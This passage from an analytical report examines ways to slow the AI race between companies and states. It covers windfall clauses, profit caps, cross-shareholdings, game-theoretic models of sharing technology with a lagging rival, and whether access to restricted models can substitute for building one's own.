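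O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting a signatory issue new shares whose claim on windfall profits comes before the clause's. This would give new investors less reason to stay away, but the company could use the exemption to escape most of its pledge. If it pledged half the profits on its first 100 shares and later issued 300 exempt ones, the pledge would cover only an eighth of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives.

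Taxation would avoid the problem of unwilling signatories, at least within one country. O'Keefe and colleagues see other advantages too, including democratic legitimacy and probably better compliance. But they doubt that governments would agree to tax and share a windfall globally, and a national tax would mainly benefit citizens of the winning company's home country. Such a tax would do little to make losing more acceptable to a rival state.

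### Who controls the money

The model also assumes that every company values the donations equally, which is unlikely if the winner chooses where they go. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that in that case a clause could make winning more attractive to the people who run AI companies.

A commenter on the post gives an example that the post's author accepts. A chief executive who owns 10 per cent of a company receives 10 per cent of its profits to spend freely. If a clause gives away half of the profits, the chief executive receives only 5 per cent personally but may control the 50 per cent given away. The chief executive can't spend that money on personal luxuries but could use it to support political causes and reshape institutions. Someone who is already rich may prefer this arrangement, and a rival with opposing politics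 has even more reason to fear losing the race.

The effect can be large in the model. In the worked example, each company fully values its own donations but rates its rival's at 0.8, which is close to a disaster. A 68 per cent pledge then reduces the leader's safety from 0.40 to 0.28. If both companies instead rate the donations at 0.3, the same pledge raises safety to 1. A clause can therefore help or harm depending on who directs the money.

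O'Keefe and colleagues do propose safeguards, such as independent distributors with enforceable duties, elected decision-makers and outside review. In the comments, the post's author replies that the criticism concerns how companies seem likely to implement a clause, and that the author knew of no company that had set up a legally binding trust. The author also doubts that boards would provide much oversight, because many technology founders have extra voting power or boards full of friends.

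The post's remedy is for all companies to name the same beneficiaries in advance. Its options include the US federal government, equal cash payments to everyone in the world and a permanent investment in the global stock market, though the author considers none of them ideal. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a similar project, a trust whose assets would belong to all of humanity and would first provide a basic income to the poorest. If companies irrevocably committed their donations to such a trust, winning would no longer give a chief executive control over the money. The companies would still have to agree that the trust spent the money well, or at least dislike its choices about equally.

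### Will the winner pay?

In the worked example, a winner that keeps its promise gets 0.80. But once it has built its AI safely, it could break the promise and get 1. If the laggard expects this, the pledge doesn't reassure it, and the leader's safety falls back to 0.40.

Bova and colleagues ask instead whether companies that signed early would want to leave once they learned who was ahead. They find that companies rarely would, although the leader might want to negotiate a smaller pledge. This is encouraging, but it concerns a race that is still going on, when each company needs its rivals to believe in the clause, whereas a company that has won no longer needs anything from its rivals.

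O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that a company with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful actors in the world. To avoid paying, it could hire better lawyers, exploit loopholes, or bribe or threaten officials. They suggest placing the contract under courts with wide legal reach, and giving the distributor an ownership stake and access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in litigation. Small payments due before the company reaches windfall profits would also help, as evidence in court that it meant to be bound. Ordinary tricks such as moving profits to a subsidiary seem manageable, since the contract can cover subsidiaries too.

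These measures make it harder for a company to break its promise while courts can still control it. They do little if the company has become too powerful for courts to control, or if its government wants it to keep the money. States face the same commitment problem with each other, usually without a court that has authority over them.

### Safer racing or no racing?

Companies also have to agree that the race is dangerous. Suppose the leader believes that its system would be 90 per cent likely to be safe without a clause, rather than 40 per cent. It would then expect a 68 per cent pledge to reduce its payoff from 0.90 to 0.80, and would refuse to sign. The companies most willing to sign may be those already most worried about safety, but the clause is needed more to influence the others.

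If the aim is restraint, a bigger problem is that in the model one company always builds transformative AI, whereas under a restraint agreement neither would. The companies choose only how carefully to build it, and the clause lets the leader be more careful because the laggard is less desperate to overtake.

A windfall clause could make such an agreement harder to reach. In the previous section's invented example, winning was worth 100, losing 0, disaster −100 and restraint 10. Suppose the winner now gives away 68 per cent and both sides value the donations at 70 per cent of their own profits. Winning is then worth about 80 and losing about 48. If the chance of disaster stays at 0.3, racing is still worth 19 to the stronger side, but its value to the weaker side rises from −9 to 10. That is about what restraint is worth, so the weaker side no longer has a reason to pay for it. If the clause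 also makes the race safer, as intended, racing becomes more attractive to both sides.

Like other ways of sharing the prize, a windfall clause would also make cheating harder to deter, raising the chance of detection needed from 51 per cent to about 82 per cent. Here the parties can't solve the problem by excluding cheaters, because the gifts go to all of humanity.

These figures assume that both sides value the donations highly and that neither would receive anything similar under restraint. If neither side valued the donations, the clause would only reduce the prize, making racing less attractive. But the mechanism Bova and colleagues describe works best when losers value the donations. A windfall clause therefore looks more useful as insurance in case nobody manages to stop a race than as a payment for stopping.

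### What companies have promised

Companies sometimes offer to share a windfall when they fear losing all of it. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the case of Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money, to be spent on social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

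The best-known commitment by an AI company was OpenAI's profit cap. When OpenAI moved away from a purely non-profit structure in 2019, it capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its non-profit parent. A cap that high probably did little to reduce anyone's desire to win, but it would have mattered if profits had become enormous.

The cap did not last that long. In May 2025 Sam Altman said that it had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

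A 26 per cent stake is more generous than the 2020 schedule at most levels of profit, since a company under that schedule would have to earn about 13 per cent of world output before it gave away the same share. But replacing the cap with a stake favours investors if profits become extremely large, which is the case windfall clauses are meant for. Under the cap, nearly all further profit would eventually have gone to the non-profit, whereas ordinary shareholders now keep most of it. OpenAI gave up the cap because of competition, and a windfall clause would have to withstand the same pressure.

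OpenAI made a more direct promise of restraint in its 2018 charter. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

In the worked example, a promise like this would help the leader more than the windfall clause would, without any payment. If the laggard stopped competing, the leader could take full precautions, which would raise the leader's payoff from 0.40 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.20 to 0.50. But the laggard could get almost 0.80 by waiting for the leader to slow down and then overtaking it. OpenAI also decides whether a rival shares its values and whether the trigger applies, so a rival would be unwise to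 rely on the promise. OpenAI kept competing as other companies caught up with it in 2024 and 2025.

Founders have also made personal pledges. Signatories of the Giving Pledge, a non-binding commitment for billionaires, promise to give away more than half of their wealth. The Founders Pledge binds technology entrepreneurs to donate part of what they receive when they sell their shares. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. These pledges could do a great deal of good, but they are unlikely to slow a race, because founders normally choose the causes themselves and would still have more money to give to them if they won.

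Public wealth funds would give the choice to someone other than the AI companies. Anthropic included national funds with stakes in AI among its policy ideas in October 2025, and OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026. O'Keefe and colleagues had considered a similar "Sovereign Automation Fund", which would buy shares in AI companies, distribute the dividends and give ordinary people votes. Such a fund would begin paying out before any windfall, so companies would be used to it by the time the sums became large. But it would be very expensive, and companies commonly have defences that stop an unwelcome buyer from acquiring even 10 to 15 per cent of their shares.

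O'Keefe and colleagues expected intense political opposition if a government acquired the shares instead. This opposition may be less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2020, since the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The effect on racing is less certain. A fund with equal stakes in every developer would give its beneficiaries no financial reason to care which one won, but founders would still care. If the fund held only one country's companies, its citizens would gain a reason to want them to beat foreign rivals.

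### Shares in each other's companies

AI companies could narrow the prize gap more directly by owning part of one another. In the previous section's simple contest, two equal companies competed for a prize of 100 and each spent 25. If each owned 20 per cent of the other, the winner's other shareholders would keep 80 and the loser would receive 20. The gap would fall to 60, and each company would spend 15. With stakes of 40 per cent, each would spend 5.

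Owning shares in each other has several advantages for AI companies over a windfall clause. The loser receives money it can use as it likes, so the companies don't need to agree on good causes. It also holds its shares before anyone has won, so it doesn't have to wait for the winner to donate. A powerful winner might still find ways to deprive other shareholders of their profits, but it would have to violate existing property rights rather than merely fail to pay.

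Companies already hold some stakes of this kind. In early 2025 Google, which develops its own Gemini models, owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic, without voting rights. If the two were the only competitors, this stake would reduce the prize gap by 14 per cent for each. That may reduce competition a little, but both companies have continued to develop frontier models. Large cross-shareholdings would not weaken founders' non-financial reasons for wanting to be first.

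Antitrust law is a serious obstacle. In the United States, the Clayton Act forbids a company from buying shares in another if the purchase may substantially reduce competition. It makes an exception for shares bought solely as an investment, and giving up voting rights may help a buyer qualify. But companies that bought shares to race less would be reducing competition on purpose. The Forum post suggests naming investors in all advanced AI companies as the beneficiaries of a windfall clause, but notes that this would probably break antitrust law too. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a public fund might also attract scrutiny if it actively managed large stakes in several competing AI companies.

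A joint windfall clause that pays the public is probably safer legally. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the Federal Trade Commission, an American antitrust authority, has acknowledged that companies can cooperate on social responsibility without harming competition. But the more openly competitors presented a clause as a way to slow one another down, the less it would resemble joint philanthropy. They would be safer if a law or formal approval from antitrust authorities counted slower development of dangerous capabilities as a public benefit.

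## Why might a rival refuse money but accept technology?

A rival might refuse money because it cannot trust the leader to keep paying. By the time a later instalment is due, the leader may be so far ahead that it no longer fears the rival and has no reason to pay. Shared technology can be easier to trust, because it leaves the rival strong enough to resume racing if the leader cheats.

This distrust can arise even between states that fully understand each other's aims and would both rather avoid a conflict. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes a state that expects to grow stronger than its neighbour. It would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but no court or police force can enforce the promise. The neighbour may therefore attack while it still can, even if it fears only a much worse peace later, not an invasion. Fearon's example is Russia before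 1914, whose growing army worried Germany and Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Austria would still have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy once Russia was stronger.

A laggard that pauses its AI development is in Austria's position, since it grows weaker as long as the leader continues. A lump sum gives the laggard no reason to stay paused, because it keeps the money even if it races. Instalments do, but the leader loses its reason to pay them as its lead grows.

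Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large and fast a shift in power must be to make a bargain impossible. Applied to AI, the most that the leader can credibly offer a laggard for pausing is:

this year's benefits + the discounted value of (all later benefits − what the leader could secure next year by racing)

Suppose AI yields benefits of 10 a year, and each side values next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's. The stream of benefits is then worth 100. A race would destroy a fifth of it, leaving 80. The laggard has a 45 per cent chance of winning, so racing is worth 36 to it and 44 to the leader. Both would do better with a permanent split worth 45 to the laggard and 55 to the leader.

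But if the laggard pauses for a year, its chance of winning falls to 5 per cent. The leader could then get 76 by racing, so it would never let the laggard have more than 24. Even if the leader gives up all of the first year's benefits, the most it can credibly offer is worth 10 + 0.9 × 24 = 31.6, so the laggard races. The leader would not even need to offer 24 by then, because 4 would be enough to keep the laggard from racing.

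If the pause reduced the laggard's chance only to 35 per cent, the leader could credibly offer up to 53.2, and a bargain would be possible. In this example, the bargain fails if a year's pause would leave the laggard's chance below about 11 per cent. So the size of the leader's budget may matter less than how quickly its lead grows.

A laggard in this position might also consider force. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

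Fearon notes that a rising state can transfer some of the sources of its new strength to the state it threatens, and may want to do so to avoid an attack. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this reason. But a concession that makes the recipient stronger can create a new commitment problem. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Whoever leads in AI takes a similar risk by sharing the technology.

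### The model

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a bargain in which the leader offers technology. The paper compares this bargain to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

Two states each have a stock of "basic" AI knowledge, and one is ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to do research. Research has a fixed cost and some chance of producing a discovery, which adds one unit to the state's stock. Because discoveries come by chance, a laggard can overtake the leader even if both do the same amount of research.

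Research can also cause an accident that harms both states equally. Stafford and Trager use "accident" broadly, to include misuse by others and technologies that destabilise relations between states. A state that receives technology from the leader avoids this risk, assuming that the leader has already found and fixed the problems.

Transformative AI is a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation so much that the race ends. Neither state knows how much more knowledge transformative AI requires, and each new discovery at the frontier has the same chance of being the breakthrough. In every later period, the state that reached it first receives a benefit and the other suffers a loss.

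Until then, the states also compete over the benefits of basic knowledge. The leader gets the whole benefit of a discovery that only it has, but loses half of that benefit to its rival if it shares the discovery.

In the proposed deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one unit of older knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader does not share the final discovery, which turns out to be transformative AI. If the laggard does research or the leader fails to share, both go back to racing and never cooperate again.

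The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, but gives up its chance of reaching transformative AI first. The leader gives up half the value of each discovery it shares, but is certain to win the race. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is doing research.

### When the gap is right

A larger gap can make a race easier to avoid, because a laggard with little chance of winning has less to give up. One that is far enough behind may stop without being paid. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. But if basic discoveries are valuable enough, a laggard will keep doing research for their sake even when it has no hope of reaching transformative AI first.

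The leader, however, shares technology partly to stop the laggard from overtaking it, so it has less reason to share with a laggard that is very far behind. A deal may therefore require a gap large enough to discourage the laggard but small enough to worry the leader, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

Their numerical example shows how narrow the range can be. They set the cost of a period's research at 1. Research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative AI. A discovery yields 0.9 a period, and each state that does research imposes average accident losses of 0.25 on both sides. Winning is worth 1 a period and losing is worth -4. The states value each period at 95 per cent of the one before.

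With these numbers, the deal works only if the laggard is two discoveries behind. The laggard breaks the deal if it is one behind, and the leader breaks it if the laggard is three or more behind. The table, calculated from the paper's equations, shows how much each side gains by keeping the deal rather than breaking it. The leader's figures are for the moment when it has to share a discovery.

| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal | Leader's gain from keeping the deal |
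|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.3 |
| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 |

The leader is tempted to withhold a discovery because doing so earns it an extra 0.45 per period forever, which is worth 9 today. If the laggard had no chance of winning, the deal would be worth only about 7 to the leader. That value would come from suffering fewer accidents and not having to share the last discovery. The leader will therefore keep the deal only if its fear of losing makes up the difference, and at a gap of three it no longer does.

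Suppose losing lowers a side's payoff by 1 a period instead of 4. The laggard will keep the deal at any gap, because losing the race no longer hurts it much. But the leader also fears losing less, and prefers to break the deal even when it is only one discovery ahead, so the deal fails at every gap. Avoiding a race here requires high stakes, even though they usually make a race more dangerous.

Whether a deal is possible also depends on how much basic discoveries are worth. With the other numbers unchanged, a laggard with no hope of winning would stop doing research without being paid to if a discovery yielded less than about 0.33 a period. Between about 0.33 and 0.5, it would continue, but the leader would be willing to share technology however large the gap became. Above 0.5, the leader would stop sharing once the laggard was far enough behind. Stafford and Trager find that if basic discoveries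 are valuable enough, no deal is possible at any gap.

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real states. The conditions for the Goldilocks effect rest partly on numerical calculations rather than a complete proof.

### Why cash deals unravel

Stafford and Trager also consider a leader that pays cash but shares no technology. The laggard's knowledge then stays the same while the leader's grows, so the gap widens with every discovery. As the laggard becomes less of a threat, the leader is willing to pay less.

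Suppose the laggard would give up racing if it fell five discoveries behind. The leader could then safely stop paying. When the laggard is four behind, it knows that the leader's next discovery will end the payments, so it would rather start racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and won't pay at a gap of four, which gives the laggard a reason to start racing at three. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the deal collapses before the leader has paid anything.

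Unlike money, shared technology keeps the gap between the leader and the laggard from widening. A laggard that is two discoveries behind today will still be two behind after the leader's next ten, so its threat to resume racing will be as serious as before. The leader keeps sharing because the consequences of stopping stay the same.

Cash deals can hold if discoveries are rare, because even a laggard that knows the payments will eventually end may expect them to last long enough to make the deal worthwhile. The last stage before the payments end lasts 2.5 periods on average if the chance of a discovery in each period is 40 per cent, and 50 periods if it is 2 per cent. A deal is therefore most likely to fail with cash but work with technology when basic discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is still a long way off. That may describe AI in some recent years, though many developers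 now think transformative AI is close.

In other cases only cash works, as the high-stakes numerical case suggests. A laggard that is very far behind would gain about 2.2 a period from doing its own research, but that research would leave the leader about 3.7 a period worse off through accidents and lost advantages. A payment of 3 a period would leave both better off. The leader also has less reason to cheat on a cash deal, because skipping a payment would save it only 3, whereas withholding a discovery is worth 9. Small, frequent payments are easier to keep making than large, permanent transfers.

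Cash has another advantage if something unexpected happens, such as a change of government in the laggard state. A laggard that began two discoveries behind and received cash would be seven behind after the leader made five more, with about a 4 per cent chance of winning a race, compared with 24 per cent if it had received technology. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes judging agreements by how little they let the first defector improve its chance of winning. By that standard, cash is better at restraining the laggard. But the laggard has to accept the deal first, and it may refuse cash because its position would keep weakening.

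Stafford and Trager mention a third form of payment in a footnote. The leader could let the laggard use an AI system over the internet without revealing how it works. In their model, this would resemble cash more than technology, because the laggard would enjoy the benefits but learn little that could help it race.

### If either side can hide its work

So far each state has been able to see whether the other is doing research and what it has discovered. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two extensions.

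In one scenario, the laggard can do research in secret. If the research goes well, the laggard may reach transformative AI first. If it goes badly, the laggard still receives technology from the leader and falls no further behind. The laggard cannot openly use a discovery that the leader has not yet shared, since that would reveal the secret research. An accident would also reveal it and end the deal.

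For some parameter values, the laggard gains by cheating, and the leader expects this, so no deal is possible. For others, the laggard keeps the deal even though the leader cannot inspect its research. This tends to happen when transformative AI is far off, or when accidents are likely or costly. Cheating would then mean paying for research for a long time, with only a modest chance of winning, to get knowledge the laggard would mostly receive for free anyway. In some cases it would not cheat even if secret research never caused accidents.

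In the other extension, the leader can hide its discoveries. The laggard cannot demand something for each discovery, so the leader shares one unit of knowledge on a fixed schedule, for example every five periods, and a missed delivery ends the deal. This protects the laggard against a leader that falsely claims to have found nothing, but bad luck can also end the deal. A leader that makes no discoveries for a long time may run out of knowledge the laggard lacks, and the laggard cannot tell that from cheating. Stafford and Trager still find that a deal can work if discoveries are moderately likely and moderately valuable, and if each has only a small chance of being transformative AI.

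Surprisingly, some deals survive without monitoring, but each extension hides only one side's work, and real rivals could both cheat at once. The result for secret research also depends on transformative AI being far away or accidents being serious. If both sides thought the breakthrough was a year away, a laggard would have a much stronger reason to cheat. Stafford and Trager expect that, in practice, deals will often require some ability to detect large-scale cheating.

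### How well does the model fit AI?

The deal differs from a restraint agreement mainly in that it restrains only the laggard. The leader continues until it reaches transformative AI, and the deal barely delays that. In the numerical case, the chance of reaching it is 4 per cent a period while one side is ahead, whether or not the laggard is racing. It rises to 6.4 per cent only if the two draw level. The deal halves the number of accidents along the way and settles who will win. If the main danger is transformative AI itself, this may not be worth much. Stafford and Trager accept that for the most dangerous technologies, a complete ban on some research may be better for humanity.

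Sharing technology in instalments might also support a pause by both sides. The leader would still have a reason to keep its promises, because the laggard could race if it broke them. But a leader that had also paused would make no new discoveries, so it could share only what it already had, and a six-month lead would not supply many instalments.

The model also has only two players. If the United States and China made such a deal, several American companies would still be competing with one another, often only a few months apart. The American government would have to make them all hand over their older discoveries, including to foreign competitors. Other lagging states might also become worth making a deal with. Technology is awkward to use in several deals because one recipient can pass on what it learns, leaving the leader with less to offer the next.

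**Basic and transformative technology.** The paper compares basic AI to civilian nuclear power and transformative AI to nuclear weapons. Civilian and military nuclear technology overlap, but less than basic and transformative AI do in the model, where every basic discovery is a step towards transformative AI. This may be realistic for general-purpose models, since methods that improve a medical assistant can also improve a system that does AI research.

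The overlap between civilian and military uses makes the laggard's promise harder to check. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, draws on research about such dual-use technologies. Inspectors need to see more when the two uses are harder to tell apart, and an inspection is more likely to reveal secrets when a state uses the technology widely in its army and economy. AI seems difficult on both counts. The paper argues that states would still accept a fairly high risk of revealing secrets, because a treaty on superintelligence would be so valuable.

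The leader could choose what to share more carefully than the model allows. Methods for detecting deception in AI systems, or a finished system for designing vaccines, would probably help a rival's frontier programme less than a new training method would. But technology was more credible than cash because it preserved the laggard's threat to race, and safer technology preserves less of that threat. Technology that was useful but completely harmless would therefore work much like money.

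Sharing technology could help the laggard race. Stafford and Trager assume that shared technology is safe for the recipient to use and that the laggard does not move closer to the leader. A real laggard might learn more from a discovery than the leader intended, or combine it with its own work. That might narrow the gap from two to one, at which point the laggard would prefer to break the deal. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a companion paper, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Sharing that accidentally helps it catch up could therefore lead it to use the risky technology, which the deal was meant to prevent.

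However, knowledge alone may not keep a laggard's threat to resume research credible. In the model, a laggard that has done no research for years can resume at full speed. A real laboratory that stopped would lose staff and experience, and its chips would become outdated. The leader might then be able to stop sharing safely, just as with cash. Knowing this, a laggard might insist on keeping a research team and a large stock of chips, both of which would also make cheating easier.

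**Measuring the gap.** If a deal works when the leader is two discoveries ahead, but not one or three, the parties need to know what counts as a discovery. Stafford and Trager leave this problem aside and suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. A date would be simpler to agree on, but it might offer less than it appears to. By the estimate mentioned earlier, Chinese developers are only six or seven months behind American ones because they can closely follow American models and methods. A promise to share everything more than a year old would therefore give them little they did not already have. The leader would have to prevent its discoveries from spreading before it could offer them in exchange for restraint. Stafford and Trager note that restricting the spread of a technology preserves the value of sharing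 it.

**Sudden progress.** In the model, each side makes at most one discovery per period, and the leader can restore the gap by sharing one unit of knowledge. If AI began to automate its own development, the leader might make several discoveries before the next transfer was due. It would then be tempted to keep them all, since the laggard would no longer be a serious threat.

Powell's analysis of bargaining over territory points to the same danger. States can avoid war through a series of concessions if each one shifts the balance of power only slightly, but a large enough jump makes war certain. If war destroys a fifth of what the states are fighting over, and they care enough about the future, that takes a jump of at least 25 percentage points in one side's chance of winning. Powell considers a jump of that size implausible when a state gives up a river or a mountain pass, but it is less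 implausible for a system that can do the work of thousands of AI researchers. A technology-sharing deal therefore looks most useful before progress becomes that fast, and the parties would be wise not to rely on it afterwards.

### Later models

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* is a July 2022 draft marked as preliminary. The Centre for the Governance of AI's web page for the paper lists no journal version, and there may not be one. More recent models examine parts of the same problem but do not include payments.

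In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies would slow down without being paid. Each can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady, slower pace. If the more advanced company gets ahead of this safety knowledge, both face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. Even if development stops, the risk continues until safety knowledge catches up.

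Suppose profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if both companies raced, and safety advances at half the speed of a race. If the companies slowed to the pace of safety, their profits would grow by 10 per cent a year. Both would do better by slowing down together if racing carried a risk of disaster equivalent to at least 10 per cent a year, but they might still race. When the risk is low, they race. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Racing stops being a stable outcome only when the risk is high. Faster progress on safety and more patient companies both make restraint easier.

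In the restrained outcome, the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what is safe, and the laggard races to catch up. This is the reverse of Stafford and Trager's deal, in which the laggard stops and the leader continues. The two differ mainly because Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the most advanced system is dangerous, while Stafford and Trager assume that anyone's research can cause an accident. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, a laggard can catch up without adding to the risk, so there may be little reason to pay it to stop while it is well behind, and it would make more sense to pay the leader to wait.

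Fudenberg and Koh are also less optimistic about secrecy. If a company can hide a new capability for a fixed time before deploying it, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The longer it can hide the capability, the harder it is to sustain restraint. This is consistent with Stafford and Trager's extensions, which show only that some deals can survive secrecy.

In Stafford and Trager's high-stakes case, a gap of either one or at least three leads to a race. Roussel and colleagues instead find that racing is most likely when the two sides are nearly equal. Their model doesn't include payments, but paying the laggard might be most useful in the case described earlier, where the laggard wants to race but the leader would rather pause.

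None of this removes the laggard's fear of what the leader will do after winning. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies whether a state about to gain a decisive advantage from AI can show that it will not use that advantage to violate another state's sovereignty. The paper adapts earlier models by Fearon and Powell, but the stronger state tries to prove that it is willing to hold back, rather than willing to fight like Fearon's states.

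Such reassurance could make a technology deal easier to reach, but it matters who receives it. If only the laggard's cost of losing falls from 4 to 1 in Stafford and Trager's numerical case, the laggard will keep the deal even when it is only one discovery behind. The leader still fears losing, so the deal now works at gaps of one and two. If the laggard makes an equally credible promise to treat the leader well, the leader's cost of losing also falls to 1. Both sides then fear losing less, but the leader no longer has enough reason to share technology at any gap.

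## Can access to restricted models replace building one's own?

Access to someone else's model can give civilian users most of what they want from AI, but it cannot give a government the security of being able to build its own. A hospital may not care who trained the model it rents to read scans, but a government that closes its own frontier programme in exchange for access has to consider what it would do if the supplier switched the model off.

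Access has an advantage over money as a payment for restraint, because money given to a rival is lost to the giver, whereas running a model for a rival uses only computing time and may be worth much more to the rival. In the earlier invented example, no payment could work if restraint was worth only 4 to each side, because together they would have 8 and they expected 10 from racing. Suppose the stronger side also lets the weaker side use its model, which costs the stronger side 1 and is worth 5 to the weaker. Together they now have 12, and a bargain is possible if the weaker side pays between 16 and 18 for restraint and access together. This assumes the weaker side could not have bought the same access during a race.

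### Forms of access

In the simplest arrangement, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests over a network. The developer can see the requests, refuse some and close an account in minutes. Dennis and colleagues discuss a more controlled version called structured access, in which the developer also limits how far outsiders can modify the model. The recipient gets nearly full use of the model without paying to train it.

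It also gets a large supply of answers on which it can train its own model, a process called distillation. Usage limits may slow this without preventing it. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had used about 800,000 examples to pass on the reasoning ability of its R1 model to smaller open models. A ministry with 10,000 employees would collect that many answers in ten days if each employee asked a rented model eight questions a day. A limit low enough to rule out distillation would make the model useless to a large organisation, so the developer has to look for suspicious patterns of requests instead.

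Information also leaks from the user to the developer. A government that asks a foreign model to find weak points in its power grid may reveal them to the developer. It could ask to run the model in a sealed data centre at home, but then the weights would be within reach of its own intelligence services.

A developer can reduce what leaks by sharing a narrow tool or an older general model. The older model reveals more than the narrow tool, but rivals may already know most of what it reveals. If the developer hands over the older model's weights, the recipient can use and modify them indefinitely, and the developer can no longer cut off access.

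The leader can also supply computing power for inference (running a trained model rather than training a new one). Dennis and colleagues distinguish cloud services that give customers direct use of the hardware from services that offer ready-made tools. Ready-made tools suit a restraint agreement better because customers who don't control the hardware have fewer ways to train a model on it. Where customers do control it, the provider could classify their workloads to check for forbidden training.

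| What the leader shares | What the recipient gains | What leaks | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over a network | Nearly all the model's abilities, within the provider's rules | Answers that help train another model; the user's own secrets | The developer or its government, at once |
| A narrow tool on the developer's servers | Help with one kind of task | Little about general-purpose training | The developer or its government, at once |
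| An older model's weights | Permanent use and freedom to modify | Everything about that model | Nobody |
| Cloud computing for inference | Capacity to run permitted models | Little about the models, but customers may try to train on it | The cloud provider or its government, at once |
| Chips that can only run models | Capacity on the recipient's own territory | Possibly the design of the chip or its model | The chip's suppliers, slowly, by refusing replacements |

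The value of access depends on the recipient's circumstances. Dennis and colleagues report that about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access. In January 2025 a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. For many of these countries, cables and electricity might be a better reward for joining an agreement than a stronger model.

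### The dependence problem

Suppose reliable access to a foreign model is worth 10 a year to a state, and its own weaker model would be worth 7. If the state gives up its own programme and the supplier then cuts it off, it gets nothing from AI that year and loses another 30 while it rebuilds. If the chance of a cutoff is c each year, access is worth 10 − 40c on average. The state should keep its own programme unless c is below 7.5 per cent.

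The state would lose 40 from a cut-off, four times what a year's access was worth to it. This gives it a strong reason to keep a restraint agreement. But the supplier can also threaten a cut-off to demand concessions unrelated to AI.

The better the state's fallback, the more willing it will be to accept access and the less it will fear losing it. If it could switch to a free model worth 7 a year, at a one-off cost of 5, its loss from a cut-off would fall from 40 to 8. Access would then be worth accepting even with a 37 per cent chance of a cut-off each year, but the supplier's threat would be only a fifth as strong.

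A leading state could also create a scarcity and then offer to relieve it. Dennis and colleagues describe a government that puts new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then eases them in return for an agreement that mainly protects its own lead. The recipient might be better off with the agreement than with the controls, but worse off than if the leader had done nothing.

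The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how suddenly access can end. Claude Fable 5 came out on a Tuesday and was offline by Friday. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a private letter restricting use of the model abroad and by foreign nationals in the United States. The department was apparently concerned that users could get round the model's safeguards. As the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* points out, Anthropic could comply only by disabling its most capable models for everyone. The suspension lasted twenty days, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026).

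The foreign users who lost access had not broken any agreement. A threat to withdraw access encourages restraint only if those who comply can expect to keep it. If they have a one-in-five chance of losing it anyway, the threat is a fifth weaker. A state deciding whether to close its own programme would also notice that one letter from an American department was enough to cut off these users.

An analysis in Lawfare argues that the rational response for other countries is to look elsewhere, and that the most available alternatives are open models from China. Singapore's national model and K2-Think, a model from the United Arab Emirates, both build on Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Developers in both countries chose Qwen in 2025, so they were not reacting to the June order, but they already had a fallback that makes an American cut-off less painful.

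Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, warn that sharing may amount to dependency and that countries outside the US–Chinese rivalry face growing pressure to choose a supplier. They suggest that a country with a large market could demand better terms. India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote, might ask for the means to develop frontier systems as well as access to them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) goes further and argues that "bridge powers" need to build frontier models together to protect their sovereignty. Governments that accept this argument will treat access as a stopgap while they build, whereas a restraint agreement needs them to accept access instead of building.

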